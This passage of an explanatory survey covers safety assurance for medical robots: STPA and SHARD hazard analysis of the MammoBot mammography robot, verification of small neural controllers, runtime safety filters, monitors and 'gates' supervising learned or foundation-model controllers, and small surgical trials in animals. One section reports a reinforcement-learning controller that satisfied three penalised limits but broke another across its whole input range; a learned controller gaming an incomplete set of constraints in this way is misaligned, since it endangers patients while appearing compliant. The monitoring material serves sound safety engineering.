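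The software branch has no comparable failure rate. A program that sets too high a force for frail patients will do so for every frail patient. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) make a similar objection to traditional methods in general, which is that software and people do not fail at random the way worn parts do. They add that accidents can happen when no component has failed. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose leg sensors gave a false signal as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew that the sensors did this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

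### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands, whether or not anything has broken. MammoBot, a research prototype from the University of York, can illustrate how it works. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a robot for patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Radiographers cannot hold the patient because of the radiation, so two robot arms support her while force sensors measure the load and thermal cameras track her posture.

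Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps.

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as injury to the patient, and which hazards could lead to them. One hazard might be that the patient loses support while leaning on the arms. Reversing it gives a safety constraint: the arms must support the patient whenever she leans on them.
2. They draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what feedback comes back. The radiographer commands MammoBot's controller, which commands the arms. Each controller also has a "process model", its working picture of the situation, such as whether the patient is still.
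3. They go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They work out why this might happen. A controller may give an unsafe command because its feedback or process model is wrong, or it may give a safe command that the equipment does not carry out.

The third step uses four types of unsafe control action. The examples below apply them to a single command, "support the patient".

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
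|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The patient leans forward and the arms stay slack |
| The controller gives the command when it is unsafe | The arms push against a shoulder that is already hurting |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The arms start lifting before the patient is ready |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The arms let go before the patient has regained her balance |

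Each entry has to state the context, because supporting the patient is the robot's job and is dangerous only in some circumstances. The fourth step relies the most on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

Leveson and Thomas claim that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that the traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) supports only part of this. Participants using STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those using FMEA, but took an average of 22 minutes longer. They scored 21% higher than those using fault trees, but took an average of 28 minutes longer.

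### Guide words and the mammography robot

Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) is an exploratory method, adapted from one that engineers developed for chemical plants. It applies five guide words to each flow of information or, in the York team's version, to each service the robot performs:

- Omission: the arm does not move when it should.
- Commission: it moves when nobody has asked it to.
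- Early: it moves before the patient is ready.
- Late: it moves after a delay.
- Value: it moves with the wrong force, speed or angle.

The guide words make it harder to overlook whole types of failure. "Omission" would have prompted the antibiotic teams to ask about missed doses.

The York team began by modelling the examination. A radiographer on the team described how mammography works in practice, roboticists explained what the machine could do, and representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a UK charity, advised on the needs of people with limited mobility. The team then drew an activity diagram, a kind of flow chart, with eight main steps from starting up the robot to releasing the patient, and decision points between them such as "Patient OK?".

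Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts then carried out the SHARD analysis. Stefanakos and colleagues do not report how many people took part, and they list no patients or patient representatives among the contributors at this stage.

Applying five guide words to 18 points in the diagram gives 90 questions. The team judged 13 of them not applicable and recorded a deviation for each of the other 77, rating 33 as high hazards. The STPA listed 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, 19 of them rated high, along with seven common user errors such as misreading the robot's status. Several entries can describe different ways of reaching the same dangerous state, so these totals are not exact counts of hazards.

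The team rated seven of the 12 "early" deviations as high, but only two of the 14 "late" ones. In those two, the robot was slow to detect a fault or to obey a request to stop. Other delays were usually no more than an annoyance. This robot should therefore wait if in doubt about starting a movement, but should not delay stopping one.

The team used SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and restricted STPA to human actions, so the study cannot show how far the two methods overlap. Even so, both lists include an X-ray taken before the patient is stable and one taken with the wrong settings.

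The requirements give a rough idea of what each method contributed. The team revised all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. It credited 13 of the 27 to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. Stefanakos and colleagues argue that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. This is plausible, but to test it the team would also have needed to do a full STPA of the robot's own commands.

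### From two hazards to requirements

In one hazard, the arms begin to move before all the checks are complete. The team listed two possible causes: nobody had confirmed that the patient was ready, or the software was still validating her posture. The original requirements did not prevent this. They required the robot to respond to the radiographer within a second and to position the patient to within 5 mm, and a robot could do both even if the patient was not ready.

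Under the revised requirements, the robot carries out a command only when it has finished starting up, the patient's posture is valid and she is ready. The one-second limit applies only once these conditions are met. Her posture must also have been stable for a minimum time before the arms assist her. After an interruption or an unexpected movement, the robot must recheck everything.

The requirements do not specify the minimum time. If it is too short, the patient may still be settling when the arms move. If it is too long, someone with little upper-body strength has to hold a tiring position while the robot waits. The analysis showed that a delay is needed, but choosing its length will take tests with people.

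The other hazard is an X-ray taken before the patient and the arms are stable. This can spoil the image, and repeating the X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. The original requirement was that the robot maintain the patient's posture and notify the radiographer if it changed. But the STPA list includes a rushed radiographer who triggers the X-ray without checking that the patient is stable. A rushed radiographer might also miss a notification. A new requirement therefore locks the X-ray until four conditions are met at once: the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms.

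A requirement that deals with one hazard can contribute to another. After a fault, MammoBot must move its arms to a "safe posture" with low force and low rigidity before staff step in. This would help a patient the arms were squeezing. But in the SHARD analysis, releasing a patient who still relies on the arms is also a high hazard. The new requirement is therefore safe only if the chosen posture still holds her up, so the designers need to repeat the analysis on the revised design.

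Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed a model of the examination and relied on expert judgement for the severity ratings. They present the requirements as a starting point for verification and validation rather than a guarantee of safety.

### Can a hazard list be complete?

The number of possible combinations is one reason to doubt that anyone could show a hazard list to be complete. A team using SHARD considers one deviation at a time. The 77 deviations for MammoBot form 2,926 pairs and 73,150 groups of three. Most would be harmless or impossible, but the team would have to consider them all to find the dangerous ones. For example, a patient might shift to relieve a sore shoulder just as a carer blocked the camera and the radiographer approved the next movement. Each event might be manageable by itself, but the combination could be dangerous.

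Hazards also vary from patient to patient. A movement that is comfortable for one person may injure another who has a stiff shoulder or cannot feel pressure on her skin. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, applied SHARD and STPA to a robot that helps people dress. From their review of earlier research, they concluded that no existing technique could comprehensively cover the risks of physically assistive robots in complex, unpredictable settings.

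Even a careful list can leave out a fairly ordinary cause. The York team lists poor lighting as one cause of a wrongly detected posture, though lighting should hardly affect a thermal camera. The team does not list a second warm body in the picture, such as a carer still helping the patient into position. They might well have thought of this on another day, or with someone in the room who worked with thermal cameras.

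Learned components add a different difficulty because they have no full specification to analyse. Safety analysis depends on complete knowledge of the system, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The report adds that robots in open environments will encounter unfamiliar things even when used where their designers intended.

Hazard analysis is still useful for learned components. If MammoBot used a learned model to detect posture, the guide word "value" would still prompt the team to ask what happens when the model's answer is wrong. The designers could then add an independent check, though they could not determine from the analysis how often it would be needed. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes an extension of STPA for such systems, but the specification would still be missing even with a better method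 of analysis.

It is also hard to measure what a list of hazards has missed. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, suggest comparing the causes that analysts identified with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime. Researchers more often compare one method with another, which cannot reveal a hazard that both missed. The length of a list is also a poor measure of its completeness. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, teams using FMEA identified 378 potential failures in one hospital's intensive care unit and 184 in another's. The second unit may have been simpler, or its team may have missed more.

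Supporters of these methods can reply that an analysis can still be complete relative to a model of the system. Leveson and Thomas describe their four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete". This is plausible because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives may be wrong for the situation, come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. SHARD offers something similar, because a reviewer can check that the team has considered every guide word at every point in the diagram, which is not possible with a list from an unstructured brainstorm.

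This is a real advantage, but a comprehensive checklist would consist mostly of specific hazards, and a complete set of categories does not supply them. The category "too early" prompts the team to ask about early movements, but someone still has to realise that a patient with a spinal injury may have a muscle spasm just after the robot has confirmed that she is still.

The analysis also covers only what the analysts put in the model. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and note that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are. Closeness matters a great deal for MammoBot. An armrest that could trap the patient's elbow gives no commands and returns no feedback, so it would probably not appear in the diagram. The analysts might still think of it when listing hazards in the first step,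 but the four types of unsafe control action would not lead them to it.

A hazard analysis can be complete only for the model it is based on. If a hospital used MammoBot with patients who stand, or asked a carer to stay in the room, the team would need to change the diagram and repeat the analysis.

Within a fixed model, though, the results can be precise enough to verify. For example, engineers can check whether MammoBot's software ever unlocks the X-ray while one of the four conditions is false. That check would not show whether the four conditions are enough, or whether a patient the software has recorded as stable is actually holding still.

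## Formal proof and runtime safeguards

Under certain assumptions, a formal proof can show that MammoBot's software never unlocks the X-ray at the wrong moment, whatever order events occur in, whereas testing can show only that the X-ray stayed locked in the cases tested. The proof's value to a patient depends on those assumptions.

### Model checking

In model checking, engineers write a simplified model of a system and a property the system should always have. A program then explores every state the model can reach and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to a violation.

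Each of the four conditions for unlocking MammoBot's X-ray, such as a stable posture, is either true or false, and the lock is open or closed, so a simple model has 2⁵ = 32 states. In 15 of them the lock is open while at least one condition is false. The model checker determines whether any sequence of events leads to one of those 15 states.

Suppose the software checks the four conditions when the radiographer presses a button, then leaves the X-ray unlocked until the exposure. The model checker would return a counterexample in which all four conditions become true, the lock opens, and the patient shifts her weight before the exposure. Ordinary testing might miss this if the volunteers standing in for patients always held still. The engineers could make the software close the lock whenever a condition fails. The lock might close instantly in the model, but in the robot it takes some milliseconds,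 and the proof covers that delay only if the engineers include it in the model.

Adding twenty yes-or-no variables would multiply the 32 states by about a million, and a continuous quantity such as the angle of the patient's shoulder has infinitely many values. Engineers therefore leave out details or reduce them to categories such as "stable" and "not stable". The proof then covers only the posture that the software has recorded, which may differ from the patient's actual posture.

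### Verifying small neural networks

A neural network has no readable rules to turn into a model, but it is a mathematical function. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the simplest kind of check of this function. Engineers specify a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y, and a solver looks for any input x in X whose output f(x) is in Y.

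One method calculates the range of each output separately. Suppose a controller steers in whichever direction has the higher score, and it must never steer left when an input x is between 0 and 1. The score for left is x and the score for right is x + 0.1, so the right score is always higher. But the left score ranges from 0 to 1 and the right score from 0.1 to 1.1. Because these ranges overlap, comparing them cannot prove that the controller never steers left for these inputs.

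The solver can cut the input range into 20 pieces, each 0.05 wide. In the first piece, the score for left is between 0 and 0.05 and the score for right is between 0.1 and 0.15, so the ranges no longer overlap. The same is true of the other 19 pieces, which completes the proof. With 16 inputs, cutting each one into 20 would produce more than 10²⁰ pieces. Solvers have better ways to choose where to cut, but Marzari and colleagues note that the work can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

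In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to a simulated kidney operation. They trained a controller by reinforcement learning to lift a layer of fat and expose a tumour. The network had eight inputs: three for the instrument's position, three for the target's position, one for the distance between them and one for whether the gripper was open. They defined a safe workspace away from the ribs and spine, and expressed its limits as 11 properties.

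One controller received a penalty during training for leaving the workspace or touching an organ, and another did not. A controller's "violation rate" is the calculated share of the input range in which it would break a property. The average over the 11 properties was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. The penalty hardly affected how much of the tumour the robot exposed. For nine properties the penalised controller had no violations, but it broke the limit on the side of the spinal column in 24.4% of the range.

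Pore and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of a violation. That is true only if the robot's chance of being in an unsafe part of the range is no greater than that part's share of the range. The instrument could spend half its time in a region that makes up 3% of the range. In 1,000 simulated runs, the penalised controller rarely entered its unsafe regions, which is reassuring, but this evidence comes from simulation, not from the proof.

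The researchers also found that a controller trained with penalties for only three of the limits never broke those three. But it broke one of the other limits across the entire input range, compared with 29.8% of the range for the controller trained with no penalties. They suggest that it may have compensated for the restrictions by moving in other unsafe ways, though they say this needs further study. If so, training a robot to satisfy an incomplete checklist can make it less safe in ways the checklist doesn't cover.

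Two years later, the same group trained neural network controllers to steer the tip of an endoscope through a simulated colon (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*). They reduced each camera image to a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values, giving the network 16 inputs. Its five outputs were up, down, left, right and straight ahead. A bright area usually means that the colon wall is close, so the four safety properties forbade steering towards a bright edge of the image.

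The researchers verified 300 controllers from ordinary reinforcement learning and 300 from a method that limits contact with the wall during training. The table shows how many broke each property.

| Property | Ordinary training | Training with a contact limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do not steer up towards a bright edge | 300 | 221 |
| Do not steer down towards a bright edge | 246 | 198 |
| Do not steer left towards a bright edge | 80 | 53 |
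| Do not steer right towards a bright edge | 167 | 161 |
| **Controllers with no violations** | **0** | **3** |

Both methods produced controllers that reached the end of every simulated colon, so a test of task success would have passed controllers that the solver rejected. In one case, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 turned a safe action into an unsafe one.

The three successful controllers are safe only in that they satisfy these four properties. A square counts as clear up to a brightness of 0.6 and as bright from 0.8, so the properties do not cover a square at 0.7. Corsi and colleagues also left fluids, polyps and movements of the colon to future work, any of which could change how brightness relates to distance.

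These networks were very small by current standards, although neither paper gives the size of the hidden layers. Corsi and colleagues used only 16 numbers as input to keep verification manageable, whereas a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528.

Checks on a single decision are still the most mature kind, according to the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues. They can miss a danger that builds up over many steps, such as a series of small turns that are each acceptable but together lead into the colon wall. Proving that a whole journey is safe also requires a model of how the surroundings respond, in this case how a living colon moves when an endoscope pushes it. The calculated limits grow looser as the journey gets longer, and may eventually be too loose to prove anything. Some newer methods show only that a violation is improbable.

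### Runtime safeguards

A designer who cannot prove that a controller is safe can still restrict what it does. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, a 2021 white paper on hazardous workplaces, advises against connecting a machine-learned classifier directly to a robot's motors. It calls for a "governor" between them that engineers can analyse more easily.

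| Safeguard | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Force or speed limit | Caps how hard or fast the robot moves, whatever the controller commands | A suitable limit for this tissue and accurate sensors |
| Forbidden region | Keeps the tool out of a marked volume | A correct and current map of the patient |
| Trusted backup controller | Takes over from the main controller when a monitor detects danger | Early detection and a backup action that is safe |
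| Safety filter | Changes a command just enough to keep a safety condition true | Accurate measurements and a robot that responds as expected |

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes how a safety filter supervises an ordinary controller and changes its commands only as much as necessary. Suppose a surgical robot must keep its tool at least 2 mm from a blood vessel. If the tool is d millimetres from the vessel, the remaining margin is h = d − 2. The filter limits the approach speed to 2h millimetres per second.

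At 5 mm from the vessel the margin is 3 mm, so the tool may approach at up to 6 mm/s. At 3 mm the limit is 2 mm/s, and at 2 mm it is zero. If the controller commands an approach at 4 mm/s, the filter allows it at 5 mm but halves the speed at 3 mm. The filter never restricts movement away from the vessel.

Even if the controller always approaches as fast as the filter allows, the margin h never reaches zero. It shrinks at a rate of 2h, so a margin that starts at h₀ is h₀e⁻²ᵗ after t seconds. A 3 mm margin shrinks to about 0.4 mm after one second and 0.05 mm after two. Engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function.

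The proof does not depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so the same filter could supervise hand-written code or a vision-language-action model. This makes it a good candidate for a core list that applies to every architecture.

Now suppose an error makes the vessel appear 1.5 mm further away than it is. When the true distance reaches 2 mm, the measured distance is 3.5 mm and the filter still allows the tool to approach at 3 mm/s. The limit reaches zero only at a measured distance of 2 mm, when the tool is really 0.5 mm from the vessel. The filter's arithmetic is correct throughout, but its guarantee applies only to the measured distance.

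The designer could raise the minimum distance to 3.5 mm, which restores the 2 mm guarantee as long as the position error never exceeds 1.5 mm. If the tool's position can be wrong by 1.5 mm and the vessel's by another 2 mm, the minimum has to be 5.5 mm. A robot with that setting could not dissect tissue 4 mm from the vessel, even if the operation required it. If the vision model fails to detect the vessel, the robot cannot enforce any minimum distance from it.

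The vessel's movement also affects how close the tool can get. If the vessel drifts towards the tool at 1 mm/s and the filter treats it as stationary, the gap can shrink to 1.5 mm before the filter makes the tool retreat as fast as the vessel advances.

Filters differ in where they get their information about obstacles. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares recent examples. Some detect obstacles with sensors, while others use a map prepared in advance or assume that the geometry is known. Some also let designers exempt an object the robot is supposed to touch. Surgical robots would need such exemptions and would have to update them during the operation. In gallbladder removal, for example, the scissors must avoid the duct until the clips are in place, and then cut it.

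Surgical researchers have begun to combine filters with learned controllers. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, trained several controllers to insert a needle by imitating experts. If the controllers disagree too much, the system returns control to the surgeon. Since this check may fail, a filter also keeps the instrument within boundaries the researchers set by hand. In a simulator, the filter prevented unsafe movements such as pulling the needle out and tearing the wound.

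Many filters also need a mathematical model of how the robot moves. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025), on a robot for removing early tumours from the digestive tract, notes that such a model is hard to derive when a robot touches human tissue. Both this robot and the suturing system use a type of filter that avoids this problem by assuming that the robot accurately follows its commanded speeds. But a surgical instrument driven by thin cables may lag behind its commands, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Marzari and colleagues similarly say that controllers with learned safety conditions "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

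### Safe-ROS

A backup controller can be simple enough to verify even if the main controller is not. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes such a system, built for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Like this robot, a hospital cart has to drive between fixed points without hitting anything.

Unverified navigation software drives the robot. A separate safety program reads the laser scanner and requests a stop if an obstacle is within 5 cm. A third program, the interceptor, normally passes navigation commands to the wheels, but replaces them with a speed of zero when it receives a stop request.

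The researchers used model checking to show that whenever the safety program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved, for a model of the interceptor, that a stop request always produces a command for zero speed. In a laboratory course of cones and barrels, they moved some obstacles while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time. In simulation, the safety program intervened so often that they adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot further from obstacles, but the safety program still intervened several times afterward.

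The property requires only that the robot "eventually" stop, which weakens the proof considerably. The original requirement was that the robot stop immediately, but the model checker could not handle explicit times. A robot travelling at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so it could hit the obstacle before stopping and still satisfy the property.

Benjumea and colleagues also acknowledge that their model checking does not account for errors in perception, delayed messages or motors that respond imperfectly. In the prototype, the safety program and the navigation software share a laser scanner and computing hardware, so one fault could affect both. The researchers do not claim that the robot as a whole is safe, and they acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job as their safety program. Verification would be more valuable for behaviour they hope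 to add that a cut-off cannot perform, such as returning to a door.

### The case for separate safety modules

Separate safeguards are especially attractive for robots that use foundation models, which are far larger than the networks in the colonoscopy study. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that these robots cannot be safe without such safeguards.

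An alternative to formal proof and runtime safeguards is to train the model itself to behave safely. Training can improve typical behaviour, but the model may still fail in an unfamiliar situation, and without a separate safeguard, nothing would stop an unsafe command from reaching the motors. Training data also contain few examples of the rare failures that matter most.

In their view, a single external safeguard would not be enough either. A filter that limits movement cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular context. A language model might detect this, but would be too slow to prevent a collision.

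Kim and colleagues therefore propose two "gates". A decision gate checks the plan before the robot acts, and can reject it or ask the user for clarification. An action gate checks each movement command and changes it if necessary, as the vessel filter does. Separate monitors give both gates risk estimates. As far as possible, these safeguards should not share parameters or training data with the model they supervise, because they might then make the same mistakes as the model.

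The example of the ward robot asked to bring water to a stroke patient shows why both gates could be useful. Carrying a glass slowly across the room breaks no physical limit, so the action gate would allow it. The decision gate could reject the plan, but only if it had access to the patient's swallowing restriction.

The argument is based on hypothetical cases rather than an experiment, and "necessary" is a strong word for that kind of evidence. The cases show that one type of safeguard can miss what another would catch, but not that two gates together catch enough.

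Kim and colleagues also concede several weaknesses. If the decision gate is itself a foundation model, it may share training data with the model it checks, and it may respond too slowly. A vision-language-action model produces no plan, so the decision gate has nothing to examine and the action gate becomes the main protection. If such a model directs the scissors towards an artery instead of a duct, the action gate can prevent the cut only if some other component has correctly identified the artery.

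It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that designers should not rely on a foundation model alone to keep a robot within its physical limits. The vessel filter can enforce a limit whatever the model commands, and engineers can state the conditions under which the filter will work.

### When stopping is unsafe

Many safeguards respond to danger by stopping the robot. Benjumea and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee safety, since the robot may stop somewhere hazardous. Kim and colleagues give the example of a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop with the pan still in its grip. Kim and colleagues suggest that the robot instead slow down, keep a metre away from the child rather than the usual 30 cm, and put the pan down further away.

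In surgery, the right response can change within seconds. The examples below are only illustrations, and surgeons would have to judge the right response for each procedure.

| Situation when a fault occurs | Risk if the robot freezes | Possible safer response |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is well clear of the tissue | Little | Hold still |
| A needle is halfway through tissue that moves with breathing | The tissue tears against the fixed needle | Let the arm yield to the tissue until the surgeon takes over |
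| A gripper is holding a bleeding vessel closed | Bleeding resumes if the stop cuts power to the gripper | Maintain the grip and alert the surgeon |
| An electric cutting tool is touching tissue | The tool continues to burn one spot | Switch off the current, then withdraw |

To choose between these responses, the robot needs to determine which situation it is in. That may be impossible if the fault is in the camera or the software that interprets its images. A designer could add a separate sensor, such as one that detects whether the gripper is holding something, but would have to do so for every situation that matters.

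Sometimes no command available to the filter satisfies all the rules. If breathing brings two vessels within 3 mm of each other with the tool between them, the tool cannot stay at least 2 mm from both. The designer must decide beforehand which rule the robot should break in such cases.

Returning control to the surgeon, as in the suturing system, also takes time. If the surgeon needs three seconds to understand the situation and take over, an instrument that keeps moving at 2 mm/s travels 6 mm, so the robot needs a safe way to behave during the handover. Designers cannot work out this takeover time from a proof. They have to measure it with surgeons who have been watching the robot rather than steering it.

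## Experiments on tissue and what small trials can show

A proof also cannot show whether a robot can clip an artery or sew a bowel, so researchers have to test it, usually on artificial tissue first, then on organs removed from animals (ex vivo) and occasionally in living animals. These experiments provide the most direct evidence that a robot can do a clinical task, but they are nearly always small because each trial uses an organ or an animal.

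### STAR: sewing bowel in live pigs

In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) tested the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) on the delicate task of sewing two cut ends of bowel together. STAR is hand-programmed. It locates near-infrared markers on the tissue, measures the surface in three dimensions and plans where each stitch should go.

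The researchers first tested STAR on artificial bowel against surgeons who used either hand-held keyhole instruments or a da Vinci robot. STAR spaced its stitches more evenly, kept their depth more consistent and hesitated less often. It then operated on live pigs, which the team monitored for a week. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that there were four pigs.

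Another review, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, reports that STAR placed 66% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt in live animals. About one in three therefore needed another try, which would not show up in a count of finished operations.

A person also took part in the procedure. The preprint, *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (2021), called the procedure "conditional autonomous" in its title, while the published title uses only "autonomous". Conditional autonomy is Level 3 on the usual scale, at which a person selects or approves the robot's strategy.

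### SRT-H: clipping and cutting removed gallbladders

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci research robot by imitation learning instead of programming it by hand. (This is not the Kim group that proposed the two safety gates.) The robot performed one phase of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon closes the cystic duct and the cystic artery with clips and then cuts both.

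The controller has two layers. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the upper layer examines the five latest endoscope images every three seconds. It then produces the next step in words (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a yes-or-no flag for whether something needs correcting, and a corrective instruction (such as "move right arm to the right"). If the flag is "yes", the lower layer receives the correction; otherwise it receives the next step. The lower layer combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

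*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, operated the robot on 34 pig gallbladders and recorded 13,188 ordinary demonstrations. They also recorded about 5,155 recoveries, which start with an instrument deliberately in the wrong place and are meant to keep small errors from compounding.

The data are less varied than one would expect from the totals. One of the two assistants recorded 94% of the demonstrations. To reuse each organ, the assistants practised with clips that could not lock and scissors that they did not fully close, and made a real cut only in the last repetition. With two tubes per organ, the dataset can contain at most 68 real cuts.

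The task has 17 steps. The robot grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips on the first tube and cuts it, returning to its starting position after each clip and after the cut. It repeats those eight steps on the second tube. Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data, and it completed the task on all eight without anyone correcting its movements. People still loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors while the robot paused.

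The robot made mistakes. Videos on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), show the clip applier heading for both tubes at once and overshooting a tube, and the gripper missing the gallbladder. Each time, the upper layer issued a correction and the robot recovered.

The robot probably succeeded every time despite its imperfect components because it could retry. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives the upper layer's accuracy as 97% for the next step, 95% for the correction flag and 70% for the corrective instruction. If each correction independently had a 70% chance of working, three attempts would fix 97% of problems. But retrying can't fix an irreversible mistake, such as cutting the wrong tube.

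In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. The extra time would matter little on a removed organ, but it would keep a living patient under anaesthetic for longer.

The experiment left out much of what makes the operation difficult:

- **Dissection.** Hansen and colleagues explain that, for the training organs, people first cleared away tissue until the duct and artery were both clearly visible. Telling the two apart is much harder before this is done.
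- **Movement.** A third robot arm held the organ still, a rack supported it from below, and the endoscope stayed in one place. Nothing moved with breathing.
- **Bleeding and leaks.** The organs had no blood flow, and a clamp on the duct kept bile from leaking out.
- **Unusual anatomy.** The team excluded about 10% of the organs because, for example, the artery crossed the duct or branched.

Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot coped when the researchers made some tests harder by changing its starting position or adding a dye that looked like blood. The dye tests whether the controller can still recognise the tubes when the colours change. Real blood also hides the tubes and keeps flowing, and somebody has to stop it.

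### Learned controllers in live animals

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) have since tested a learned controller on living tissue that bleeds and moves. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, they trained it to remove a rabbit's appendix. A surgeon provided 849 demonstrations by operating on four live rabbits with ordinary keyhole instruments fitted with motion sensors. Two robot arms then attempted the operation once on each of four other rabbits, cutting the tissue with an electric instrument.

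The surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. The surgeon also pressed a key to set the controller to one of four phases: approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. The team had intended software to recognise the phase from the endoscope images, but it agreed with the surgeon in only 24.6% of control steps. The endoscope used in the live operations produced images unlike those in the software's training data, which is another case of distribution shift.

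The robot completed three of the four operations without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety program that monitors the arm's joint limits stopped the robot at the handover, before the learned controller could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

Yee and colleagues believe theirs is the first learned controller to operate an electric cutting instrument in a living animal. But it was in control for only 34, 17 and 15 seconds in the three successful operations, about 66 seconds in total, all on a single day.

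The paper also reports that the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed whenever the controller applied current. The system blocks the current unless the jaws are closed, so this result is at least as much a test of that safeguard as of whether the controller learned to cut safely.

The team's preparatory work shows that a convenient measure can be misleading. They compared 31 designs in a simulator, running each 16 times. One design choice was how much of a large pretrained image model to retrain for surgery. A keyhole instrument has to pivot where it enters the body, so the simulator recorded a violation if the shaft strayed more than 10 mm from that point.

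| Blocks of the image model retrained | Average error in predicting the surgeon's movements | Runs with a violation | Runs that reached and gripped the tissue correctly without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The more of the model the team retrained, the better it predicted the surgeon's movements in recordings, but the more often it strayed in the simulator. A checklist item requiring only a low prediction error would have favoured the most dangerous design in the table. The team chose the design with one retrained block. Its 81% is probably somewhat too high, because the best of 31 results from 16 runs each is likely to be partly due to luck.

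Other recent work in live animals gave the robot a smaller role. In a 2025 experiment cited by Yee and colleagues, Long and colleagues trained controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation, then had them hold back tissue, pick up gauze and place clips in a live animal. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot steered the camera during kidney removals in live pigs while a surgeon operated. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in pigs, but surgeons controlled the humanoid robots throughout, so the study is not evidence about autonomy.

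Tumour removal is at an earlier stage. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* reports only three previous studies in which a robot autonomously removed a complete tumour mass, one of which used rubber tumours in silicone. None of the three dealt with imaging while the tissue deformed and the instruments blocked the view.

### Ultrasound on people

Ultrasound robots are easier to test on people because the probe stays outside the body and the examination does no lasting harm if the robot limits its force. *UltraDP* (2025) describes a robot that scans the carotid artery in the neck. It must move from low on the neck up to the point where the artery divides, keeping the artery in the centre of the image. Two sonographers provided the training data by performing 210 scans on 21 volunteers, and the researchers collected more data from new volunteers to check whether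 the controller generalised.

*A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions* (Qin, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a robot that can move the probe safely by itself and one that can also judge whether the images are good enough for a diagnosis. It describes a thyroid-scanning robot, developed by Su and colleagues, that does some of both. The robot finds its starting position from the patient's posture, searches for the thyroid with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and adjusts the probe to improve the image. In tests on people, it showed potential to match manual examinations in image quality and in the information it gave about nodules.

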